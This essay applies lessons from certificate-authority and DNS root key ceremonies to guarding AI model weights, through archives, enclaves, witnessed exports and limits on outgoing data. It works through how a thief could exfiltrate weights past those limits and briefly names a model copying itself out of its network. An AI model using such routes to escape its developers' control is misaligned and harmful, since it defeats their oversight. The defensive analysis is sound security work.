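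IdenTrust's compliance team learned of the mistake about an hour later, and the company reported it publicly on 3 May. Staff revoked the stray root certificate in another ceremony on 7 May. Some commenters on Mozilla's tracker doubted that creating it had broken any rule. Two who disagreed about that saw no concrete security risk, but one of them objected to a CA key signing certificates that nobody can revoke.

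A commenter, Martijn Katerbarg, then noticed that the certificate contained a type of policy notice that the rules forbid, and that the planned subordinate certificate seemed to contain it too. IdenTrust confirmed this and revoked the subordinate certificate as well. The linter, the operator and the witness had all missed this fault. The witness had little chance of catching it, because the certificate matched the plan.

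IdenTrust first proposed regular reminder training for witnesses. Another commenter, Mathew Hodson, replied that the employees had surely been trained already, and suggested that the software repeat the command that had worked in the test. IdenTrust instead split its software into two programs, one for root certificates and one for subordinate ones, so that staff choose between them before the ceremony. This should prevent the same slip, but it would not have prevented the forbidden notice, which was in the design.

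Katerbarg also questioned restarting so quickly with a key that browsers trusted. IdenTrust replied that the operator and the witness had paused to discuss the error thoroughly, though by its own timeline the pause lasted at most five minutes.

The witness might have caught the wrong parameter by reading the command aloud before the operator ran it. CCAT's *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook*, written for a project at the University of Cologne, has the witness do this for every command, and the operator then confirms the output line by line. This gives the witness a task before each signature, when an objection can still prevent it.

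| Ceremony | Faulty result | Who noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdenTrust, April 2024 | A root certificate that nobody had planned | The operator | Minutes at most |
| IdenTrust, the same afternoon | A subordinate CA certificate with a forbidden notice | An outside commenter | Under three weeks |
| eMudhra, April 2025 | Eight CA keys that anyone could guess | An outside researcher | About 18 months |

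At both companies, outsiders were able to find faults that insiders had not recognised because the certificates were public. eMudhra could have found its fault much sooner, since Sectigo warned it about invalid signatures two months after the ceremony.

### Why the public cases give no failure rate

Few errors in CA ceremonies are public. Anyone may open a compliance case on Mozilla's tracker, according to Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard*. CCADB, a database of CA certificates that browser makers share, requires CAs to file a separate report for each matter. But these rules help only after somebody recognises a fault. IdenTrust's mistake produced a certificate that others could examine, but if its witness had left the room for ten minutes, outsiders would have seen nothing unusual.

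CAs also don't publish a count of their ceremonies, so nobody can calculate a rate from the known errors. IANA does list every DNS root ceremony, and none of the 63 is known to have involved misuse. If each had a 4.6% chance of misuse, and outsiders would have learned of any case, the chance of a clean record would be 0.954⁶³, or about 5%. The record alone therefore makes a risk much above 4.6% per ceremony unlikely, but it can't rule out 2% or 3%. Confidence that the risk is far lower has to come from how the ceremony works.

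### Research on ceremonies that include people

Computer scientists use "ceremony" in a wider sense. Carl Ellison introduced the idea in *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), and *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) summarises it as a network protocol extended to include the people who take part. A ceremony's designer therefore has to plan for people's actions, which a protocol's designer can leave to others. By this definition, visiting a secure website is a ceremony. *Out to Explore the Cybersecurity Planet* (2021) also gives boarding a flight as an example, and calls security ceremonies extremely hard to get right, particularly because of the human factor.

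People can strengthen a ceremony because they are good at recognising somebody they know. The root procedure uses this ability by having a Verisign representative whom the participants know read out the hash. But people can also weaken a ceremony, because they forget things and lose concentration. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* also summarises the work of Carlos and Price, who recommend that designers avoid giving users tasks they can't manage, make wrong actions impossible where they can, and not rely on people to authenticate strangers or digital objects.

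IdenTrust first responded with training, which left the wrong action possible. It then used separate programs, which came closer to preventing it. ICANN's word list makes it easier for people to authenticate a digital object, but the check still depends on them.

Other researchers try to analyse ceremonies mathematically. *Actor Network Procedures as Psi-calculi for Security Ceremonies* (2014) connects a graphical way of describing ceremonies with a formal language for communicating processes, to let software help prove that a ceremony is secure. According to the paper, this is harder than for ordinary protocols because ceremonies contain hidden assumptions and analysing them requires a model of human behaviour.

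*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) models a procedure in which a guest identifies themselves to a machine. It assumes that the machine works properly but the guest may deviate by accident. The same approach would suit key ceremonies. An analyst could suppose that the operator gets each line of the script wrong in turn, and look for a later step that would catch the error before the key is used to sign. At the DNS root, comparing hashes would catch a wrong file. At IdenTrust, the witness's attention was the only check on a wrong parameter before signing.

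### Is it theatre?

Critics can reasonably ask whether the safes, sealed bags and witnesses mainly serve to impress people. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* warns that "ritual can imitate control". A solemn event in a restricted room may inspire confidence even if a few people hold all the power, nobody records the exceptions, or outsiders can't check the result. Davies describes the root ceremony's purpose as ensuring trust in the process, which a good performance could also do.

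At least one element of the root ceremony does fit the charge. At the debrief after Ceremony 52, someone asked what value a smartcard PIN has when it is printed in the script. According to Foley, IANA answered that it would do without the PIN if possible, because it relies on physical protection of the cards. The new HSMs don't use a PIN.

In its defence of ceremonies, BTW Media argues that their value depends on whether the declared purpose, script, observed actions and output all agree, and whether outsiders can test this. The root ceremony does well by that standard, because anyone can compare the script with the annotated version, rebuild the laptop's software and verify the signatures. An ordinary CA ceremony does less well, because outsiders usually get only the auditor's report and the certificates.

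The ceremony's defenders also argue that it deters insiders. An insider at the DNS root would need accomplices and would have to act on camera or leave broken locks behind, and would probably be discovered either way. The argument is good, but evidence for it is hard to find because an insider who decides against a theft leaves no trace. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who corrupted the laptop's firmware or the HSM before the ceremony, since witnesses could watch every step without noticing the tampering.

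BTW Media adds that a quiet, automated change can be well governed too. DigiNotar's daily check of certificates against customer records had no witnesses, yet it flagged the intruder's certificates as soon as staff repaired the check.

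## How could a key ceremony be used to guard AI model weights?

A CA's private key can be as short as 48 bytes and can stay inside an HSM for as long as the CA uses it. The weights of a large AI model are much harder to lock up. A developer could still hold ceremonies for an unused copy of the weights, or for the small keys and approvals that control access to the copies in use.

### How weights differ from a signing key

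Developers rarely say how large their best models are, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. That is about 20 billion times the size of the CA's key, and no ordinary HSM could store it.

An HSM can use a key without revealing it, but developers have no comparable device for weights. Each time a model produces a word, the accelerators (the specialised chips that run it) multiply numbers representing the text by a large share of the weights, which must be decrypted first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data, but so far these are much too slow for normal use of a large model.

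A model in use also exists in many places at once. The developer splits it across several accelerators, and a popular service runs many copies, often in more than one data centre. ICANN keeps the root KSK at only two sites.

Weights also change far more often than keys. KSK-2017 signed for eight years, but a developer saves new versions of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a training run and then adjusts the finished model, so a quorum could not meet for every checkpoint.

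The size of the weights gives the defender one advantage. A thief could write a private key on a slip of paper, but copying a terabyte takes time and network capacity, and somebody may notice.

No standard design for a weight ceremony seems to exist. The practice of CAs and ICANN suggests three arrangements, which a developer could combine.

### An archive that only a ceremony can open

A developer could take one copy of the weights offline and treat it much as ICANN treats the backups of the KSK.

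1. Staff encrypt the weights on an isolated machine with a new random key, and record the hash of the encrypted file.
2. They copy the file to two sets of drives, seal these in numbered bags and lock them in safes at two sites.
3. They store the decryption key in an HSM that only a quorum can unlock, or divide it into shares among several holders. None of the holders can reach the drives alone.
4. When the developer needs the archive, the quorum, the staff and some outside witnesses meet and follow a script. They check the seals and compare the file's hash with the recorded one.
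5. The quorum unlocks the key. An isolated machine decrypts the weights and immediately encrypts them again for the machine that will use them.
6. Staff wipe the isolated machine, put everything into new bags and publish the annotated script.

This would protect the archive from thieves and from an intruder who wanted to destroy the developer's only good copy. It would suit a model that the developer has retired, or has finished training and decided not to run. A failed lock or a missing key holder would matter much less than at the DNS root, because an archive has no signatures that expire.

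A key ceremony would protect only the archived copy of the weights. If the developer still runs the model, a thief would go to the servers instead of the safe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, gives an example of how little an archive might cover. Anthropic limits its Mythos 5 model to invited users, but its more widely available Fable 5 has the same weights with more filters around them. Locking up an archive of Mythos 5 would therefore do little to protect the weights while Fable 5 is running.

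The developer would also have to find and delete every other copy of a model's weights before it could say that only a ceremony gives access to them. ICANN can say this about the KSK because it made every copy in a ceremony. Model checkpoints tend to accumulate in storage systems and backups, and nobody at a ceremony could confirm that all the extra copies had been deleted.

### A wrapping key and a list of approved software

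Software must be able to decrypt a deployed model's weights at any hour, without anyone present. A wrapping key, which encrypts other keys, makes this easier to control. The developer encrypts each version of the weights with a separate data key, then encrypts that data key with the wrapping key. People only have to guard the wrapping key, which is as small as a CA's key and can stay the same when the weights change.

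The developer also needs a safe place to decrypt the weights. Some processors and accelerators can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what code the enclave is running. Engineers call this approach confidential computing, and the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks it fourth in importance.

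1. In a ceremony, a quorum has an HSM generate the wrapping key.
2. The participants approve a list of the software that may receive the weights. Each entry is a hash of a particular version of the program and the firmware beneath it. The quorum signs the list.
3. After each training run, software encrypts the new weights with a fresh data key, and the HSM encrypts that key with the wrapping key. This step needs no ceremony. Staff can keep the encrypted weights on ordinary disks.
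4. When a server starts, its enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation that includes the software's hash and the temporary public key, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. A key server checks the signature and looks for the hash on the approved list.
6. If both are in order, the HSM decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key, so only that enclave can read it. The enclave then decrypts the weights.

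Some research designs for small devices include parts of this. In *Tessera* (2026), each chip has a private key in its fuses, and the developer creates a random 256-bit key for each model. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes that an attacker can easily obtain the encrypted model, so the protection depends on the decryption key. The encryption must also detect tampering. Otherwise, according to the paper, an attacker might flip bits in the encrypted file and work out the weights from how the model's answers change.

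The arrangement would protect copies on disks, in backups and on the network, and would guard against cloud company staff who can reach the servers but can't add software to the list. This protection depends on the enclave working as advertised. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable state hackers, lists several gaps in current accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the server's main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise resistance to physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract the weights.

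Software on the list could also leak the weights through an ordinary bug. The witnesses could approve it without knowing about the bug, because they can't tell what a program does from its hash. IANA lets anyone rebuild the ceremony laptop's system, but an AI developer would probably let only an auditor inspect and rebuild the software that runs its best model.

If staff update the software every week, the quorum has to meet every week or let somebody else approve new versions. *Tessera* ties each model's key to a hash of the certificate used to sign the software, so any program signed under that certificate would apparently qualify for the key. This makes updates easy, but whoever controls the signing key can write a program that reads the weights, so that key needs as much protection as the wrapping key.

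The wrapping key must stay active because servers restart at all hours, so it has the same weakness as DigiNotar's keys in 2011. If only the key server checks the approved list, an intruder who controls that server could skip the check and request any data key from the HSM. To prevent this, the HSM itself would have to verify the attestation and the quorum's signature on the list.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that enclaves are easier to use for running a model than for training one, though in principle they could cover both. Training is also when the weights change most and when researchers want to look at them.

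Some cloud services already use something close to the approved list. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Outsiders can verify this policy. Anthropic has published a technical approach to running models this way. More recently, the company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, which would lock weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proposal's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, so it does not yet show that the scheme works with real chips.

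### Witnessed approval for every export

Developers could require a ceremony whenever they need to move weights out of the protected environment, for example to a new data centre or a partner's servers.

1. The person who wants the export writes down which model it is (by its hash), where it is going, why, and when the recipient must delete it.
2. The recipient creates a key pair inside its own HSM or enclave. The participants confirm the public key's fingerprint over a separate channel, as ICANN does with Verisign's file.
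3. The approvers and witnesses compare the request with what is on the screen. A quorum then unlocks the HSM, which encrypts the model's data key for that recipient only.
4. Staff copy the encrypted weights to drives, seal them and send them by courier. The encrypted data key travels separately.
5. The recipient checks the seals and the hash, and the developer adds the export to a permanent log.

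This would make theft harder and give the developer a list of every place it had sent the weights. DigiNotar lacked this kind of record for its certificates.

The rule is useless if a thief has an easier way to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the "weight enclaves", the isolated parts of a network where software can use the weights directly. If a model takes up *S* bytes and the limit is *B* bits per second, a thief needs at least 8*S*/*B* seconds to send it out.

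| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief might shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality. However, a thief who needs three months may end up with a model the developer has already replaced.

The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers. A service that produces 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, needs 3.2 megabits per second. A thief who took over that whole channel could remove a terabyte in 29 days. The draft standard therefore assumes that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave. It suggests reducing that output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary. It also calls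 for monitoring, because a thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

Under the draft, anything over the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, and the obvious time to hold a ceremony is when the media leave. But this could happen often. The draft mentions the speculative idea of training a model at several sites and carrying the results between them on drives every day. Witnesses to daily ceremonies would probably soon stop reading the hashes carefully.

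The draft also requires two people to authorise operations on the most sensitive weights. It allows the developer to enforce this with approval software or by splitting knowledge of a key between the two people. In the simplest version, one person holds a random number *a* of the same length as the key *k*. The other holds *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 where they match. Each number alone is random and reveals nothing about the key, but combining them recovers it, since *a* ⊕ *b* = *k*. Splitting the key is safer than relying on approval software, because an intruder who controls that software still doesn't have the key. The two people should combine their numbers inside an HSM, because on an ordinary computer, whoever runs it could keep a copy of the key.

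An export ceremony can't control what the recipient does with the weights after decrypting them. The recipient would need the same protections as the developer, and the developer would have to rely on a contract or an attestation to know that the recipient had them.

### Misuse that leaves the weights in place

An offline archive, a wrapping key and a witnessed export all control custody of the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the model was running without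 the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights. None of the three arrangements would have changed this incident, because the servers were authorized to hold the weights and were answering requests as usual.

A competitor can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and the resulting model gets measurably better at coding, hacking or biology. Distillation captures only part of what the original can do, but it needs no access to the weights.

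### What developers say they do

Anthropic (2026) keeps its older plans for securing model weights on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. In October 2024, it planned to replace permanent high-level access to weights with temporary access. To get access, staff would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and obtain a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

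In May 2025 the company activated these and other protections under ASL-3, its security standard for models above certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic argued that such limits are effective because the weights are large, the same reasoning the later draft standard uses. That month it also narrowed the standard's scope to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state.

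Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls on weights, according to ai.rud.is, but none is an offline archive or a ceremony. They include requiring approval by two people, limiting bandwidth, allowing only approved programs to run, and making holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six, so readers can't tell how completely any particular control works.

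No AI developer is publicly known to hold scripted, externally witnessed ceremonies for its model weights, though some may do so privately. Approval by two people resembles a quorum, but in Anthropic's published accounts both approvers are apparently its own staff, and no outsider watches. Ceremonies are most useful against dishonest insiders, but Anthropic's current standard does not cover the most capable of them.

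Other companies have made their promises mostly in policy documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A policy is weaker evidence than an account of controls in operation, and much weaker than the footage and logs that IANA publishes after each root ceremony.

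| Safeguard | Published practice | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Anthropic requires two for access to weights | Keys divided between people; at least one specially vetted custodian takes part |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic, described as preliminary in 2025 | A hardware limit low enough to make theft impractical |
| Confidential computing | Azure, for running models | Enclaves on the accelerators themselves, for training too |
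| Offline copies | No public example | Encrypted drives for large transfers |
| Scripted ceremony with outside witnesses | No public example | Not in the draft standard's controls for approvals and transfers |

### RAND's security levels and their successors

Most public discussion of weight security uses a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a developer could withstand, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with vast resources. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are separate standards, despite the similar names.

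Later work has extended the levels without replacing them. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the top level, by 2028 or 2029. A developer at that level should be able to resist an operation by about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Version 0.1 of the draft, dated March 2026, focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds to an existing catalogue of US government security controls. Thiergart and colleagues list security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic in the acknowledgements, but say this does not mean that the chiefs endorse the whole draft.

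The draft is mainly meant for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. The network it describes has no outside connections, so the developer couldn't serve a public chatbot from it. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same approach to the methods and know-how behind models, with 44 attack routes and five levels of its own. Ceremonies do little to protect these insights, since one employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

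The original scale is still the one most commonly used. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said neither was fully at Level 3. She said that to improve, they would have to isolate systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict staff access, all of which could slow model development. Anthropic had said in August that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers.

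A developer that followed the SL5 draft would have trouble holding a ceremony in ICANN's style. The draft bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing from "Red Zones", the hardened areas where people may store or process protected weights and secrets. The ban is reasonable, since a camera near the equipment could leak secrets, but it would stop the developer from publishing the kind of footage that lets people outside the room check a root ceremony. Outside witnesses could enter only with a constant escort from the most highly vetted staff.

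The developer could avoid part of this problem by splitting the ceremony between two rooms. The list of approved software contains only hashes, which reveal nothing about the weights, so participants could review it in an ordinary room with cameras and outside witnesses. Each approver would sign the list with a key on their own device, and the HSM in the Red Zone would accept only a list with enough valid signatures. Observers could confirm who approved which software, but they would have to rely on the developer, or an auditor with access to the Red Zone, to verify that the HSM enforced the list.

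## Which lessons from signing keys apply to model weights, and which do not?

A signing key is valuable only because other people's software accepts its signatures. Once browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, its keys were of little use to an attacker. Model weights work for anyone who has a copy and enough hardware, even if no one else trusts that copy. The lessons CAs and ICANN learned about how intruders get in and what evidence remains after an intrusion therefore apply fairly well to weights, but their lessons about recovering from a theft mostly don't, because recovery depends on browsers and resolvers refusing the stolen key.

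### Intruders go where the secret is in use

DigiNotar's intruder used a remote session on the CA server and did not need to enter the guarded room. Comodo's attacker used a partner's account, and the attack on DigiCert began with a support chat. Thieves of model weights will probably also take an indirect route, through the servers that run the model.

A similar break-in would do more lasting damage at an AI developer. DigiNotar's HSM signed whatever the intruder submitted, but the keys apparently never left it, so the intruder could sign only while they had access. An intruder with the same control over a server that runs a model could copy the weights from its memory, unless an enclave prevented it, and keep them after losing access.

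The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding environments from weight enclaves and let only tested and signed code run there. If the hardware enforced these rules, they would block the remote desktop sessions and home-made scripts that DigiNotar's intruder relied on. Experiments that AI models write for themselves would run elsewhere on the network, without direct access to the weights.

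### Records that can clear a model

Fox-IT ruled out misuse of one set of DigiNotar's keys mainly because their smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault. A developer could use similar evidence for an archived model. If the drives were still in the sealed bags whose numbers witnesses had recorded, an intruder almost certainly hadn't copied the model from them. The developer would still have to show that no other copy was online, which is harder.

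The weights of a model in service are always unlocked, so a record of when they were unlocked would be useless. A count of outgoing data might work instead. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, gives the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than 10 gigabytes of anything.

Suppose a working version of the model takes up at least 100 gigabytes, and a meter outside the intruder's control shows that only 60 gigabytes left the site during a break-in. The developer could then rule out theft of a working model over the network, though not on a physical drive. This would work best at a research site that sends out little data. A busy public service sends out so much that the count would rarely rule out theft.

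### Logs out of the intruder's reach

DigiNotar couldn't list what its keys had signed because the CA logs were on the servers the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend putting the log server behind a one-way gateway, a device that lets data through in only one direction. An intruder could still send false entries to the log server but couldn't delete the true ones. They also advise against letting one person run both the systems and the firewall, since administrators want to make access easy for users and firewall operators want to restrict it.

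All of this applies to weights, but an intruder could also hide pieces of the weights in log entries and collect them from the log server. If that server is outside the weight enclave, its traffic has to count towards the limit on outgoing data. Keeping the server in the same hardened building, with different administrators, would be safer.

### Locks, flights and discontinued hardware

A jammed safe delayed one root ceremony in 2020, ICANN moved the next one across the country because of the pandemic, and it abandoned a new KSK because an HSM was discontinued. Ceremonies for weights would use similar equipment and people, so developers should expect similar trouble. Delays are tolerable for archived weights, but if the only HSM with the wrapping key fails, servers can't decrypt the weights when they restart. A second HSM at another site should therefore hold the key too.

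A second site doesn't help much if both sites depend on the same product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) reports that the maker's decision to discontinue its hardware security module became known just after IANA had announced a new KSK for use from about 2025 to 2029. The decision affected both of ICANN's sites and Verisign, according to IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone KSK*. IANA bought spare units while it looked for another supplier.

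A developer could prepare for an HSM manufacturer leaving the business more easily than ICANN can. It could encrypt each model's data key separately under two wrapping keys, created in different makes of HSM at different sites, and neither wrapping key would ever have to move. If one manufacturer left, the servers would use the other HSM. ICANN can't do this so simply, because resolvers around the world would first have to trust both keys. The disadvantage of having two wrapping keys is that a thief could attack either one.

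ICANN relied on a reserve of signatures in 2020. A developer's equivalent would be a list of approved software that stays valid for several months, in case the quorum can't meet. This is less risky than a stock of DNS signatures, since the developer's own HSM checks the list and can stop accepting an entry. It would make sense to let two people remove an entry but require the full quorum to add one. An intruder who gained the power to remove entries could shut the service down but couldn't use that power to obtain the weights.

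In his slides on contingency plans for the root, Davies wanted the conditions for departing from the normal rules to be more precise and mapped out in advance. An AI developer whose service was down would be under far more pressure than ICANN to skip the quorum, so it should also settle those conditions in advance.

### How slow would a leak have to be?

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a low enough limit on outgoing data might stop even a thief who controlled every server running the model, and that such a limit is relatively simple to enforce.

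How low the limit has to be depends on how long an intruder goes unnoticed. DigiNotar took 18 days to notice the intruder in the network segment that held its CA servers. To make the theft of a one-terabyte model last that long, the limit would have to be about

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (18 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5.1 million bits per second

DigiNotar didn't shut the intruder out on the day it noticed the intrusion, and the last known traffic from its network to the intruder's addresses was on 22 July. Counting to that date gives a period of 21 days, which lowers the limit to 4.4 megabits per second.

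A thief could also shrink the model first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is likely feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. That would cut the terabyte to 125 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Time at one bit per weight |
|---|---|---|
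| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours |
| 5 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 0.6 megabits per second | 154 days | 19 days |

If a thief can compress the model that far, the developer would need a limit of about 0.6 megabits per second to make the theft take longer than DigiNotar's 18 days. DigiNotar is only one case. AI developers presumably watch their networks more closely than it did, but the hackers they worry about are also better at hiding.

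Low limits on outgoing data are difficult for a popular service. At 5 megabits per second, a site can send out 54 gigabytes a day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, nearly 20 times as much. A limit high enough for all that text would also let an attacker send out a one-terabyte model in a day.

A thief who used the whole channel would block every customer's answers and be noticed, so the spare capacity matters more than the total limit. If the limit is 100 megabits per second and customers use 80 on average, a thief who kept to the remaining 20 would need 4.6 days to copy the weights. Splitting the service among many sites with low limits would help against an intruder at one site, but an intruder at all of them could take a different part of the model from each.

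*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests lowering the limit by compressing the answers, because text generally compresses better than weights do. The most capable models would get the strictest limits. They would only answer questions from a weaker model outside the protected area, and each answer would have to fit within a fixed number of bits. The weaker model would then write the full reply to the user.

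*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving a server must match a request that came in. An intruder would have to keep sending requests to extract the weights. If the developer also checks who its customers are, those requests would leave a trail.

### Nobody can revoke a copy

Firefox was blocking eMudhra's weak keys within three hours of the report, but revocation is often slower. Most of DigiNotar's remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November 2011, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some after that, with extra precautions. Still, a revoked certificate eventually becomes worthless to a thief, because it can only deceive people whose software still accepts it.

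Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use them without anyone else's acceptance. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people had already downloaded the model and could keep using it.

The closest equivalent to revocation for model weights works only if the thief hasn't decrypted them. If someone steals encrypted drives but not the data key, the developer can re-encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one, which makes the stolen drives useless. This is a good reason to store and send the drives and the key separately.

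Other measures make a stolen model harder to exploit without disabling it. Researchers have proposed forensic watermarks, hidden patterns that would let a developer recognise its own model and perhaps prove the theft in court. A developer could also ask cloud companies to refuse to run the model, but that wouldn't stop a state with its own data centres.

### Replacing the secret

If somebody stole the KSK, ICANN could make a new one at almost no cost, and the old one would lose its value as resolvers stopped trusting it. A developer whose weights are stolen can train another model at great expense, but the stolen one will still work as well as before. It loses value only when better models become available to the thief. The thief can't sign anything in the developer's name, though, so the developer's customers are not at risk of the kind of impersonation that DigiNotar's victims suffered.

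Replacing the weights does work against tampering. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers altered weights as well as stolen ones, and warns that tampering could produce a model that performs worse or helps in a targeted attack. A developer with an archived copy and a witnessed record of its hash could restore the original.

The developer might also be able to disrupt a slow theft by rearranging the weights while it is under way. Units in a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If software reshuffled them every few days, a thief who needed weeks to copy the weights would collect pieces that didn't fit together, though a skilled thief might still be able to match them up.

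### What could do the work of public logs?

Certificate Transparency works because a forger who wants to fool Chrome's users has to publish the evidence, but someone running stolen weights doesn't have to publish anything. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also advise CAs to check browsers' status queries for serial numbers they don't recognise, but a stolen model sends no queries to the developer.

A public log could still record which software the developer allows to handle the weights.

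1. The developer submits the hash of each approved program to an append-only log that other organisations run.
2. The log returns a signed receipt, much like a CT timestamp.
3. The HSM releases a model's data key only to an enclave whose attestation matches a hash with a receipt.
4. Auditors and the developer's own staff search the log for programs they can't account for.

An insider who wanted to approve a program that leaks the weights would then have to put its hash on public record.

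Apple already runs a similar system to protect users' data. Its Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some AI requests from iPhones since 2024, lists its server software in a public log, and the phones send data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry. The same mechanism could control the release of weights.

Public logging is less developed for model weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to support attestation, and want buyers to test a sample of chips to check that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned code. Their attestation requirement doesn't include a public log. The Weight Custody Manifest is still at the demonstration stage. No developer is publicly known to keep such a log for its best models' weights.

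It's also unclear who would read such a log. Google could tell at once that it hadn't requested Symantec's certificate for google.com. Outsiders don't have that kind of knowledge about an AI developer's software, and they can learn little from a hash unless they can inspect the program. Auditors could do more with the log, but Certificate Transparency's great strength was that it didn't depend on auditors.

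### Is the root key the wrong comparison?

ICANN uses the KSK about four days a year, while a model's weights are in use whenever it generates text. The weights themselves are therefore much more like a CA's issuing keys, which ceremonies hardly protect once they are in service.

Like model weights, the DNS root's zone signing key (ZSK), which Verisign operates, is in constant use. The key signing key (KSK) is used only once a quarter, to sign the ZSKs that resolvers should accept. A developer could likewise leave the weights in constant use and hold ceremonies for rare decisions about them, such as sending them to a partner or opening an archive.

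Raising the limit on outgoing data may be the best candidate for quorum approval. A thief in a hurry would want the limit raised, legitimate reasons to raise it should be uncommon, and waiting a few days for a quorum would do little harm.

The reply fails if an intruder can get around the decision. DigiNotar required two people to approve each certificate, but the CA server signed without checking that they had. A ceremony for setting the outgoing limit would offer just as little protection if an administrator could change the limit remotely. The comparison with the ZSK also fails after a theft, because a stolen ZSK stops working when the KSK's signatures on it expire, usually within months, whereas stolen weights remain usable.

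### Predictions that could fail

Two separate causes, the safe and the pandemic, forced ICANN to postpone or move ceremonies in about 16.4 years. If such interruptions happen at random and continue at this rough rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−10 × 2/16.4), or about 70%. The other predictions rest on judgement.

| Prediction | Incidents behind it | What would show it to be false |
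|---|---|---|
| At most two of the first ten well-documented thefts of leading models' weights will involve an offline archive | DigiNotar, Comodo, DigiCert | Three or more do |
| A developer that holds quarterly ceremonies for weights will postpone or move at least one within ten years | The safe and the pandemic in 2020 | All forty take place when and where the developer planned |
| The first serious failure at such a ceremony will be a mistake that participants failed to stop, such as a faulty script | eMudhra, IdenTrust | Someone steals a key or weights during a ceremony first |
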